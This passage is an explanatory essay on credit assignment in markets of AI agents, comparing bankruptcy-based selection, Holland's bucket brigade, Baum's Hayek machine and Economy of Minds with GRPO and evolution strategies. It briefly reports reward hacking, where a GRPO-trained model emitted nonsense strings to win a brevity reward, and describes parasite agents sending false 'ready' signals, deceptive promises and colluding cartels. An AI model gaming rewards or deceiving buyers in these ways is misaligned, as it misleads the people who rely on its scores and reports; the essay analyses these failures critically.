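Here aₜ is the action at step t, which for a language model is the next token, and sₜ is the text so far. The model gave that token the probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The gradient ∇ lists how quickly the logarithm of this probability changes with each parameter. R is the reward for the whole answer, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for other answers to the same question. If an answer's reward is above the baseline, the update tends to make its tokens more likely.

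Evolution strategies add random noise to the parameters instead and test the altered models. With N altered copies, the estimate is

g = (1/Nσ) × Σᵢ Rᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i, σ sets the size of the noise, and Rᵢ is that copy's reward. Suppose a model had only one parameter and σ were 0.1. If a copy with noise of +1 scores 0.6 and a copy with noise of −1 scores 0.4, the estimate is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1, so the parameter should go up. A real model has billions of parameters, and each copy changes all of them but receives one score. The estimate makes no use of what the copy wrote.

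Bankruptcy loses detail as a teaching signal, but reinforcement learning often loses some too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. GRPO samples several answers to a question and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so an unnecessary step in a correct answer gets as much credit as the decisive one.

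A policy gradient can do better than bankruptcy if each action has its own reward. Suppose an agent makes 100 separate decisions, each with a profit whose standard deviation is 10 units, and a new habit adds 10 units to the profit from one decision. If the agent can see that decision's profit, it needs about 8 trials with the habit and 8 without for the difference in average profit to reach two standard errors. If it sees only the total profit, whose standard deviation is 100 units, it needs about 800 of each. This advantage disappears when nobody can tell which decision produced the profit.

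A market that copies its best agents scores whole agents, as evolution strategies do, but it uses the scores more crudely. In the one-parameter example, the poor score of 0.4 helped show which way to change the parameter. A market removes the agent with the poor score and may copy a successful one, but it does not use the poor score to determine how to change the remaining agents.

### How much information a bankruptcy carries

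Information theory puts a limit on what an event can convey. If an event happens with probability p, learning whether it happened gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = ½. An event that almost always or almost never happens conveys little, because the result is rarely a surprise.

In the accuracy market of Pilgrim and colleagues, an average of 0.74 of the 20 agents went bankrupt each round, a probability of 0.037 per agent. Whether an agent survives therefore conveys an average of at most about 0.23 bits per round. A bankruptcy conveys about 4.8 bits and a survival only 0.05.

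The choice of parents adds to this. Each parent came from the five most profitable of about 19 survivors, so knowing which agent it was conveys at most log₂(19/5), or 1.9 bits, about the agents' profits. The table compares these signals with some others:

| Signal | Most it can convey |
|---|---|
| Survival or bankruptcy in the accuracy market | 0.23 bits per agent per round |
| Survival or bankruptcy in the token market | 0.47 bits per agent per round |
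| Choice of a parent | 1.9 bits per replacement |
| Right or wrong, for an agent that is right 37% of the time | 0.95 bits per answer |
| A grade with 16 equally likely levels | 4 bits per answer |
| A comment of 50 words | About 300 bits |

The last row uses an estimate of one bit per character of English. Over 25 rounds, removals and choices of parents in the accuracy market could together convey about 150 bits, half as much as the comment.

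These are upper limits, and the amount of useful information can be much smaller. Some bankruptcies are bad luck, and much of a comment may be politeness. A grade can be noisy too. If luck varies as much as skill, and both follow a normal distribution, a grade on a fine scale conveys only half a bit of information about skill.

Reward can also be sparser than bankruptcy. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a pass-or-fail reward on very long tasks gives less than 1 bit per million tokens the model writes. Bankruptcy in the accuracy market gave at most 500 to 700 bits per million tokens, because each answer took only a few hundred tokens. It would give far fewer if an agent worked for months before going bankrupt.

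Reinforcement learning nevertheless keeps working, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats as a puzzle. Part of the explanation must be that a single bit can be very useful to a model that already knows a lot. If a model can solve a problem either carefully or hastily, one bit is enough to specify which method it should use.

### Evolution strategies on large models

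Evolution strategies train networks using only a score for each whole model, so they are a way to test whether such scores are enough to train something as large as a language model. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues found that evolution strategies performed comparably to reinforcement learning on games and control problems, but they used populations of about 10,000 and networks much smaller than language models.

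Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 altered copies at a time. The main task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older policy-gradient method.

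The researchers also rewarded a model for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes scored well by producing brief strings of nonsense symbols, unless it was penalised for moving too far from the original model. When trained with evolution strategies, it did not do this in their runs, even without a penalty.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) soon published a rebuttal, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gaps as 3 to 4 points, but on Countdown the smaller model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies.

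The two teams' results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown show how much the set-up matters. Qiu and colleagues reported 14.8% for GRPO at best and 37.3% for evolution strategies, while Abdi and colleagues reported 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for evolution strategies. GRPO scored 41.6 percentage points higher in the second test, where the two methods were only 3.4 points apart, so the large advantage for evolution strategies in the first test may owe a lot to a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in implementation, settings or evaluation as possible reasons for the discrepancy.

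In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that evolution strategies outscored GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four tasks after 300 rounds of updates. But when they trained a model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds each, evolution strategies changed its parameters 87 to 107 times as much as GRPO did.

They explain this as a random walk. Many parameter changes hardly affect the reward, so the scores cannot cancel the noise in those directions, and the noise accumulates. The distance from the starting point should then grow with the square root of the number of updates. The distances after the four training stages were 87, 123, 150 and 173, very close to 1, √2, √3 and 2 times the first.

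A lineage of prompts can drift for the same reason. Suppose a copy gains one sentence about checking its sums and another about greeting clients warmly, and then earns more than its parent. Its success spreads both sentences, even if the greeting made no difference to its earnings.

Researchers still disagree about whether drift does harm. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies reduced a model's performance on an older task by about 10% from its best, while GRPO left it stable. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, however, the score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

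Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved models' weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other abilities. Undoing most of the smaller weight changes also preserved most of the improvement on the trained task. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets, which is plausible because both Abdi's and Hoy's teams trained on only 200 examples per task.

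In Ba and colleagues' harder experiment, GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 47.7% to 52.9%, while evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained with evolution strategies solved 78.9% of problems at least once, and the model trained with GRPO solved 78.0%. That gap is small, but in several other tests GRPO made repeated attempts less successful than before training, apparently because the model's answers became too similar.

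Scoring whole models can teach a large network about as well as GRPO in some settings, despite the lost detail. These experiments are not evidence for bankruptcy, though, because each copy received a graded score and lasted for only one evaluation, and the researchers combined all the copies' scores into every update. A market that only removed the worst copies would have provided much less information for learning.

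### Feedback in words

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) kept the model frozen and evolved its prompts, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, but gave the model that rewrites them a record of what went wrong. GEPA runs a prompt on a few tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program. A language model then identifies the instructions that caused the errors and revises them. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, it joins the pool of possible parents.

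On six benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 trial runs per benchmark and GRPO used 24,000. Most of GEPA's runs only checked candidate prompts, and it needed 79 to 737 training runs to find its best prompts. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%, but the test had 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

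The scores come from held-out tasks. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points without further changes.

It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from the written feedback, because GEPA edits prompts while GRPO adjusts parameters. The count of trial runs also leaves out the calls to the model that reads the feedback. A version of GEPA that saw only scores would be a better comparison.

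One GEPA experiment isolates the effect of choosing which prompt to revise. With the same feedback and rewriting, always revising the prompt with the best average score gained 6.1 points across four benchmarks, while GEPA's own rule gained 12.4. That rule keeps any prompt that does best on at least one task, unless another prompt is at least as good on every task. When choosing which prompt to revise, it favours those that lead on many tasks. The operator of an agent market could similarly copy the best agent for each kind of client, instead of only the richest agents overall.

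### Agents as actions

In Cross's rule, a learner tries out actions and changes their probabilities. In a market, the learner corresponds to the whole population, and the actions correspond to individual agents, whose shares change. A bankrupt agent therefore learns nothing from its own failure.

Bankruptcy also limits how many failed experiments an individual agent can survive. A reinforcement learner can fail thousands of times in training and keep what it has learned. If a better method took several failures to master, a new agent in the accuracy market would probably go bankrupt before it benefited from it.

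Money can act as an ordinary reward if an agent sees its balance and remembers what it did. After each problem, the agent could tell from a gain of 100 or a loss of 400 whether its answer was right, well before it went bankrupt. The agents in that market had no memory or feedback, so they could not learn this way.

Even a visible balance is less informative when agents share a job. If one agent finds the documents, another translates them and a third deals with the client, the client's payment does not show whose work earned it, unless the agents also pay one another.

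## Payments between agents as credit assignment

When several agents work on a job in turn, each can buy the unfinished job from the agent before it. An agent that leaves the job in good shape can then sell it for more than it paid. If the last agent instead kept all the client's money, the others would go bankrupt however useful they were. If they all shared the money equally, a useless agent would earn as much as an essential one.

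### Holland's bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland developed this idea for programs made of many if-then rules. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes the problem of deciding which early rules deserve credit for "setting the stage" for a later success. Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. Rules that fit the current situation bid for the right to act, and the highest bidders win. A winner pays its bid to the rules that created the situation, then collects the bids of the rules that act next. Any reward from outside goes to the rules active at that moment, and the program doesn't need to record which rules did what.

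Suppose three agents handle a translation job for which the client pays 10 units:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the documents | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Translates them | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Delivers the work | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The gains add up to 8, which is the client's payment minus the 2 units that the first agent paid for the job.

Now suppose the last agent formats the work badly, so the client pays only 6. The last agent loses 2 units on every job, while the other two still gain 3. If it starts with 20 units and never changes its bid, it goes bankrupt after ten jobs. Splitting the payment equally would have hidden which agent was responsible.

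Losses can also move back along the chain. If the next-best delivery agent offers only 4 for a finished translation, the translator starts to lose 1 unit per job.

Holland's rules bid a fraction of their strength, and more specific rules bid a larger fraction, which can help a general rule survive. Suppose a general translator pays 6 for each job and earns 10 on every job except legal contracts, which earn it nothing. If one job in four is a contract, its average profit is 1.5 per job. If a legal specialist outbids it for the contracts, the general translator avoids those losses and makes 4 on each job it still wins.

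### Prices as predictions

Temporal-difference learning is a standard reinforcement-learning method for estimating how much reward will follow from each state. It does not wait for the final result. After each step, it moves the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, r is any reward received between them, and α is the step size. The expression in brackets is the prediction error.

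Holland's rule leads to the same equation if one agent acts at a time. Let an agent bid B, a fraction β of its strength. It pays B, receives r from outside and then receives the next agent's bid, B′. Its strength changes by r + B′ − B, so its bid becomes

B ← B + β[r + B′ − B]

The bid serves as the estimate, and the agent's gain serves as the prediction error. With β = 1/8, the gains of 3, 3 and 2 in the translation example raise the bids from 2, 5 and 8 to 2.375, 5.375 and 8.25. If the client keeps paying 10, all three bids approach 10. An agent whose work brings in only 6 lowers its bid from 8 towards 6, getting halfway after about five jobs. It can therefore avoid bankruptcy, unlike an agent with a fixed bid.

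Profits shrink as the prices become accurate. Once all three agents bid 10, none of them makes a profit, although the client would pay nothing without the translator. An operator who then removed the least profitable agent could easily remove an essential one.

Other market designs also link prices to expected reward. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a general version in which agents at equilibrium have an incentive to bid the value of the state they are buying. Holland's full system matches temporal-difference learning less closely, because a rule that applies in many situations has only one strength for all of them.

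The strengths are a distribution of wealth, so this is learning by the population, as in the coin market. Holland relied on a separate process, such as a genetic algorithm, to create new rules from strong ones.

### Long chains and parasites

Credit moves back only one agent per job, so a long chain learns slowly. Holland acknowledged that a reward takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps earlier, and that counts only the time until the first money arrives. If ten agents start with bids near zero and β is 1/8, the first agent's bid takes nearly 80 successful jobs to reach half its final value, and with a hundred agents it takes about 800.

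Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active for a whole plan, such as "going home". This rule is still active when the reward arrives, so it gains strength. The next time the plan begins, the general rule pays the rule that started the plan. The first step can therefore get credit on the second attempt, no matter how many steps separate it from the reward.

A serious weakness of this remedy is that active rules share the final reward, so a rule can earn money just by being active at the right time. If four rules share a reward of 10, each gets 2.5. If a useless fifth rule joins them, each gets 2, and the useless rule profits if it bids less than 2.

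Holland considered a parasite that sends the signal a buyer is waiting for without doing the work. For example, an agent might announce that a document is ready to translate when it has not opened the file. In Holland's example, the buyer also checks the environment, finds that the conditions are wrong and often does not buy, so the parasite loses its bid. This protection disappears if the buyer can see only the announcement, as in *Evolving Deception*, where clients chose between promises they could not check. Holland mentioned the harder case, in which an honest rule and a parasite are active together, but set it aside. If the buyer pays 8 and the two rules split it equally, the parasite gets 4.

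### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to close these loopholes by making the rules of the economy stricter. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced his system, which is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) tested a later version in which the agents began as random computer programs.

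One agent at a time owns the whole problem. In each auction, every agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the problem and estimates the value of the result. Each agent bids its estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the current owner, carries out its own actions on the actual problem, receives any reward, and then auctions the problem again. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) has since applied this payment rule to language-model agents.

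A rich agent creates mutated copies of itself, gives each some starting money and takes a share of its profits. The system removes an agent when its wealth falls below the amount it started with. Agents also pay a tiny tax for each instruction their programs execute.

Baum and Durdanovic wanted this economy to satisfy three conditions:

- Some agent owns everything of value.
- Agents trade only voluntarily. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself.
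- Trade conserves money, so whatever one agent pays, another receives.

They argue that if agents also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward that comes from outside. Otherwise its profit would have to come from another agent, which would refuse the trade. The first agents were far from rational in this sense, but the researchers expected the irrational ones to go broke.

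### Stacking blocks

The main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The system had to copy the first stack, which it could not touch, by moving blocks among the other three. It could move only the top block of a stack and received a reward only if it announced that it had finished and the copy was correct. With three colours there are about 10⁹⁵ possible stacks of 200 blocks, so memorising solutions would not work.

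Training began with small puzzles and moved on to larger ones as the system improved. In some runs, the researchers also supplied a function that counted how many blocks were correct so far. Their results compare with those of other methods as follows:

| Method | Target stacks solved |
|---|---|
| Hayek machine with the counting function | 200 blocks, almost 90% of the time in the best run |
| Hayek machine without it | About 50 blocks |
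| Temporal-difference learning with the counting function | 8 blocks |
| Temporal-difference learning without it | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming, at best | 4 blocks 80% of the time, 5 blocks 30% |
| Hill-climbing | About 4 blocks |

Genetic programming evolves complete programs, and hill-climbing keeps changing one program as long as its score improves. The results for temporal-difference learning and the best result for genetic programming come from an easier version of the task, in which the experimenters announced when the copy was complete.

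The agents had divided up the work. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about a thousand "stackers" tried different ways of adding correct ones, and "closers" announced that the puzzle was finished. Most agents' bids rose with the number of correct blocks, but cleaners also bid a fixed amount. Cleaners therefore won at the start, when few blocks were correct, and stackers won later. Solving a large puzzle could take hundreds of agents in sequence.

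The difference between 200 blocks and 8 is weaker evidence about the effect of payments than it looks. The neural network for temporal-difference learning received only the top five blocks of each stack as input. It also evaluated one move at a time, while an agent in the Hayek machine could make tens of moves before the result was evaluated. Baum and Durdanovic consider these longer sequences essential. Genetic programming is a fairer comparison because it used the same programming language, but it had to evolve one program for the whole task. A person can write a program that solves every puzzle of this kind, so the Hayek machine's achievement was to discover a method starting from random code.

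The system passed the tests of learning used for lineages, because its performance came from experience, remained in its programs and carried over to new puzzles. No agent's program changed during the agent's life, and a stacker by itself could not solve a large puzzle. The ability to solve large puzzles belonged to a set of lineages whose actions and bids fitted together.

Baum and Durdanovic also let some agents specialise in writing new ones. After a week, this version did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the specialists' new agents with ordinary mutations. The specialists had apparently learned something about making useful agents. But they took so much computing time that the whole system did no better than the simpler version.

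On Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle about moving a car out of a traffic jam, the Hayek machine solved 15 of 40 problems across all its runs, and at most nine in the same run. Genetic programming solved none of the full problems. The sales from one solution look much like the translation example:

| Agent | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
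| 1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

The last agent won two auctions in a row, so the second time it paid itself. It lost money on this puzzle because it overestimated the reward, but it was profitable on others.

The system also solved about half of a Rubik's cube, then stopped improving. Each further improvement needed a longer piece of code that did not disturb the solved part, and no shorter version was useful. Payments can reward useful code once an agent runs it, but they do not make long pieces of code easier to find.

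### Breaking the rules

Baum and Durdanovic's strongest evidence for their rules comes from runs in which they broke them. When they chose each auction's winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, the system never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. They regard random selection as a violation of property rights because making the highest bid no longer guarantees that an owner keeps the problem.

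However, random choice not only weakens property rights but also gives bad agents more chances to act. If each of 100 auctions has a 5% chance of choosing an agent that ruins the work, only about 0.6% of attempts will avoid all such agents. Bad moves could therefore cause some of the damage even if the agents' incentives stayed the same.

The money experiments are easier to interpret. When new agents brought in money from outside, or a programming bug created some, the system learned to exploit the extra money and cooperation disappeared. When the tax on computing was too high, the economy collapsed into nearly random agents. *Compuchemical Economies* (Somers, 2010) quotes Baum's explanation, from his later book, that the early agents in a chain go broke when money leaks out. If each sale lost 1% of the money, at most about 13% of the final reward could reach the first of 200 agents.

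This is a practical concern for language-model agents because every agent pays for its tokens. A long chain of agents can be worthwhile only if the final reward covers every agent's running costs. But if an operator gives each replacement agent free credit, agents may learn to collect the credit instead of serving clients.

### Bubbles

Even a market that conserves money can set the wrong price for a while. Suppose a client will pay 10 for a job, and five agents buy it in turn for 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 without improving it. The first four gain 2 each, and the last loses 8. This is a speculative bubble, in which early buyers profit by reselling for more than the final reward.

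If the last agent has 80 units and never changes its bid, it can do this ten times. The four useless agents before it look successful and may become rich enough to copy themselves. Once the last agent goes bankrupt, the fourth has to sell to the client and loses 6 each time, so the bubble collapses from the end of the chain backward. If an operator instead keeps replacing the last agent with one that bids 18 and starts with 80 new units, the bubble can continue indefinitely.

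Prices can be too high even without speculation, because the winner of an auction is often the agent that overestimates most. Suppose 1,000 agents estimate the value of the same job with independent, normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 units too high on average. Bankruptcy corrects this in the long run by removing agents that keep overpaying, but it may also remove agents that do good work but bid too high.

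### Agents that learn what to bid

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang and colleagues instead had agents learn to bid. The researchers treated each state of a task as an item in its own auction and looked for rules under which agents pursuing their own rewards would solve the whole task.

Earlier systems mostly made the winner pay its own bid, so an agent that bid the full value of a job made no profit. Chang and colleagues used a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a job is worth 10 to an agent. If its best rival bids 7, the agent can bid anything above 7, pay 7 and gain 3, but if it bids 6 it gains nothing. If the rival bids 11, the agent can win by bidding 12, but it pays 11 and loses 1. Bidding 10 is never worse than any other bid, so the agent doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid.

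Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report the main theoretical result, that a Nash equilibrium of this market produces the best possible policy for the whole task. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The result does not guarantee that learning agents will reach that equilibrium, and a market can also have bad equilibria. If no agent bids for finished translations, nobody profits from translating, so an agent that could deliver translations never receives any.

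A second-price auction can also pass back too little credit. If a finished translation is worth 10 to one buyer and 4 to the next, the translator receives only 4. Two equally good buyers solve this because their competition raises the price to 10.

In this design, individual agents learn from their own gains and losses and can improve their bids. Resetting an agent's balance need not erase what it has learned. Bankruptcy is no longer necessary for the market to improve.

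### Trading parts of a job

In all these auctions, the buyer takes over the whole state of the task. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a "deep" market and propose a "wide" one, in which agents trade separate goods. On a website project, for example, one agent could buy photographs and sell edited images while another worked on the text. Neither would have to estimate the value of the whole website, and they could work at the same time.

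An agent in a wide market can work out what to pay for its inputs from the prices of its outputs. Suppose banners sell for 20 and icons for 5, and one more photograph lets the agent produce an extra half of a banner and fifth of an icon. The photograph is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 11. Repeating this calculation from the customer back to the first supplier applies the chain rule in the same way as backpropagation, the method used to calculate how each parameter of a neural network contributed to an error.

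Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present this as a research proposal, without experimental results. They assume a procedure that finds prices at which supply matches demand for every good, and acknowledge that finding them is often intractable. A related forum post, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, develops the mathematics further but acknowledges that the final customers' preferences still have to come from outside the model. If those customers pay only for brevity, as in the token market, accurate prices will reward every agent in the chain for helping to shorten the answers.

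## Economy of Minds, a market of language-model agents

Holland's agents were if-then rules, and Baum's were short programs. In June 2026, Qi and colleagues introduced Economy of Minds, a system with similar payments between agents written in plain English. The agents all run on one frozen language model and differ only in their prompts, bids and balances. The goal is close to Baum's in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), which was to give each agent a motive to improve the whole system's performance.

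Economy of Minds combines elimination, copying with variation and payment between agents. Its performance improved on several hard tasks, but a language model also rewrote the agents' prompts, apparently after analyzing their mistakes. It is therefore hard to tell how much the market contributed to the improvement.

### How the market runs

Each agent has two prompts, one describing when to act and the other describing what to do. At every step, the model reads each agent's first prompt alongside the current state of the task and outputs yes or no. Agents with a "yes" enter an auction. The highest bidder follows its second prompt and pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner pays the operator, and the last one collects the reward for the finished task.

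An agent in Economy of Minds gets one bid when it joins and keeps it permanently, whereas agents in the Hayek machine calculated a new bid for each situation. The auction therefore ranks the awake agents in a fixed order, and the judgement about what a situation needs comes from the language model's yes-or-no answers.

The operator changes the population by the following rules:

1. **Bankruptcy.** If an agent runs out of money during a task, the operator deletes it, restores the other agents' earlier balances and runs the task again without it. This continues until no agent goes bankrupt or the attempts run out.
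2. **Rent.** Every few tasks, all agents pay a fixed charge, which gradually removes those that rarely win.
3. **Mutation.** The operator copies the richest agent with a small change to its prompt. Qi and colleagues call this exploitation.
4. **Amendment.** The operator replaces a bankrupt agent with a version whose prompt tries to correct its failure. They call this exploration. At regular intervals, the operator also adds mutated copies of the richest agent or amended copies of the poorest.
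5. **Newcomer bids.** The first time a new agent wakes up, its bid becomes slightly higher than the highest rival bid.

Suppose two translators bid 5 and 6 for a job, and the next agent will pay 10 for the translation. Each newcomer bids slightly more than the highest existing bid. The first bids 6.1, wins and gains 3.9, and the next bids 6.2. Bids keep rising until an agent bids more than 10 and loses money on every job it wins. This rule gives every newcomer a trial, but it also ranks the newest agent first before anyone knows whether it performs well.

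Replaying a task cancels any money the surviving agents made from the bankrupt agent during that attempt, but they keep what they earned from it on earlier tasks. New agents start with money that, in the published pseudocode, does not come from their parents. Rent takes some money back out, but this choice is still risky because Baum and Durdanovic found that cooperation collapsed when new agents brought in outside money.

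### What the theorem promises

Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, bids approach the value of the best available agent. Take one situation that keeps recurring. Let V* be the highest average income that any eligible agent could earn by acting in it, counting both the reward and the payment from the next agent. Let β be the highest bid among agents that keep winning there and never go bankrupt, and let ε be the most by which a newcomer can outbid its rivals. In the long run,

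V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*

The upper limit holds because an agent that bids more than its average income eventually runs out of money. For the lower limit, if the top bid is well below V*, a newcomer nearly as good as the best possible agent can bid slightly more and still make a profit. Bad luck could still bankrupt it. An agent that starts with 5 units, gains 1 on 60% of its jobs and loses 1 on the rest has about a 13% chance of going broke. But if good newcomers keep arriving, one eventually survives. A survivor's income has to cover its bid, so a survivor that bids close to V* must be nearly as good as the best possible agent.

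The theorem assumes that near-optimal newcomers keep arriving. The market can select good agents, but in these experiments they had to come from the language model that wrote the prompts. The theorem also assumes that average incomes stay constant, even though an agent's income depends on other agents' bids, which change with the population. And it describes an unlimited number of trials, whereas training lasted for 100 mathematics problems and 30 finance tasks.

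A second theorem compares the auction to a coordinator that always picks the best agent. If every bid is within some margin of the true value of letting that agent act, the auction loses at most twice that margin per step. The theorem allows an agent to bid differently in each situation, but each agent in the experiments had a single bid. If a translator is worth 8 on letters and 2 on contracts, its single bid must be wrong by at least 3 on one of them. It could avoid this by waking up only for letters, but that again relies on the language model's judgement.

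Bankruptcy also removes agents that persistently bid more than they are worth, but it may not remove groups of them. Payments within a group cancel out, so two agents could sell an unchanged job back and forth as long as together they received at least as much from others as they paid out to them. Qi and colleagues accept that such a cartel could survive and even become a monopoly.

### Results on five tasks

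Most of the experiments used "partial" agents, each restricted to one role, one tool or a short answer. After training, Qi and colleagues froze the population and stopped all payments, births and deletions, so the test scores measure what training had stored in the prompts and bids.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% correct, up from 15.9% | One unrestricted agent: 51.9% |
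| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% correct, up from 4.2% | One unrestricted agent: 44.3% |
| Financial research | 60.0% correct, up from 45.0% | One unrestricted agent: 45.0%. Debate among restricted agents: 50.0%. Self-improving unrestricted agents (GEA): 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | GEA: 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |
| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | One unrestricted agent: 43.1. DOSA, a specialised search method: 80.2 |
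| Cost of sending data between clouds | $657 at best | OpenEvolve, a program that evolves code: $930. Repeated attempts by several agents: $999 |

The agents practised on 100 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, starting with the easiest. Planners proposed a step, executors carried it out and verifiers checked it, with limits of 64 to 256 tokens per answer.

The 57.0% score came from the best run. The average was 43.9%, eight points below the single unrestricted agent's 51.9%. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Kempner Institute, where some of the researchers work, compares the 57% with the single agent's score but omits the average. Nobody can know in advance which run will be best, and choosing it by its test score makes it look better than it is. The single agents' scores were also the officially reported ones, so the testing conditions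 may have differed.

The starting score was low mostly because of the restrictions. The same model solved about half the problems when it could write a full solution, so it started 36 points below its unrestricted score. An average run recovered 28 of those points. That is useful if agents have to work within tight limits, but it is elicitation of ability the model already had.

Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 10% to 20% with both models. Qi and colleagues interpret this as transfer from easier problems. However, the last 20 training problems came from the hardest level, so the final score also reflects direct practice. The score just before those 20 problems would be better evidence of transfer. When training went from hard to easy, final accuracy was about 47%, compared with 57% in the normal order. The best and average runs in the normal order differed by 13 points, so chance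 could explain this difference too.

**Finance.** The agents answered questions about company filings. One could search the filings, another could search the web, and others could read pages or retrieve stored documents, but none could do the whole job. The test had only 20 questions, worth five points each, so the market's lead was equivalent to three questions over the single agent and two questions over each of the other two methods.

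**Science.** The test again had 20 questions, all open-ended research problems, and all the agents used Gemini-3-Flash. The 20.0% is the best score at any checkpoint, a point at which the researchers tested the evolving population. A population with an 8.5% chance on each question would score at least 20% in about one test in twelve. If it took ten independent tests, its best score would be at least 20% more than half the time. The averages are a fairer comparison, and they still favour the market over GEA, which also evolves its agents, but by little more than one question.

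Qi and colleagues also claim that reasoning habits transferred between sciences. They followed a line of executor agents whose founder's prompt had four general instructions, such as showing algebra and checking units. After five generations the prompt had eight, including instructions to count equations against unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the problem. Descendants of this founder took part in nine of the eleven training tasks that the population completed. Agents scored 0.90 on a task about the spectroscopy of platinum compounds, although earlier mutations had come from subjects such as cosmology and pharmacology.

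These are sensible instructions for almost any science problem, so they could plausibly have carried over. But the researchers did not give the spectroscopy task to the founder, which might have done just as well. They acknowledge that their evidence is not a controlled test of particular instructions. An average of 8.5% on new questions also suggests that the benefit was limited.

**Chip design.** The agents had to decide how a chip should divide up the calculations in 24 layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The score is the energy used multiplied by the time taken. A single agent using the same language model achieved about nine-tenths of the market's improvement over DOSA, so most of the gain came from using a language model rather than from the market.

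The market's designs were on average 2.2 times better than DOSA's across 24 layers (geometric mean). Four layers had gains of 12 to 37.5 times, which implies an average gain of only about 1.4 times on the other 20. DOSA's design was about 2.5 times better on one of the eight layers listed in detail.

The agents repeatedly arrived at a pattern called output-stationary dataflow on the layers with the largest gains. Each output of these layers is a sum of many products. The pattern keeps the running total in fast memory on the chip until the sum is complete, so the chip uses less energy moving unfinished totals. Nobody gave the agents this pattern, and they earned rewards only for breaking the previous record.

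This is good evidence that a reward for results can lead agents to a general design principle. It is weaker evidence that the agents discovered the principle, because engineers already knew the pattern and it was probably in the model's training data. Checking whether the single agent's best designs also used the pattern would help show whether the market was needed to find it.

**Cloud data transfer.** The agents edited a program that chooses routes for copying data between cloud regions. The original program's routes cost about $1,035. According to the project page by Qi and colleagues, each round continued from the program left by the previous one. Costs could therefore fall even if the agents never improved. Giving the original program to both the founders and the trained population would separate improvement in the agents from progress already stored in the program.

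The market needed 30 rounds and OpenEvolve had 300 iterations, but a round and an iteration are different amounts of work. One round could include 22 turns, and at each turn every agent decided whether to wake up.

### What the amending model contributes

The finance experiment offers the best clues about which parts of the system mattered. Qi and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average score | Best score |
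|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
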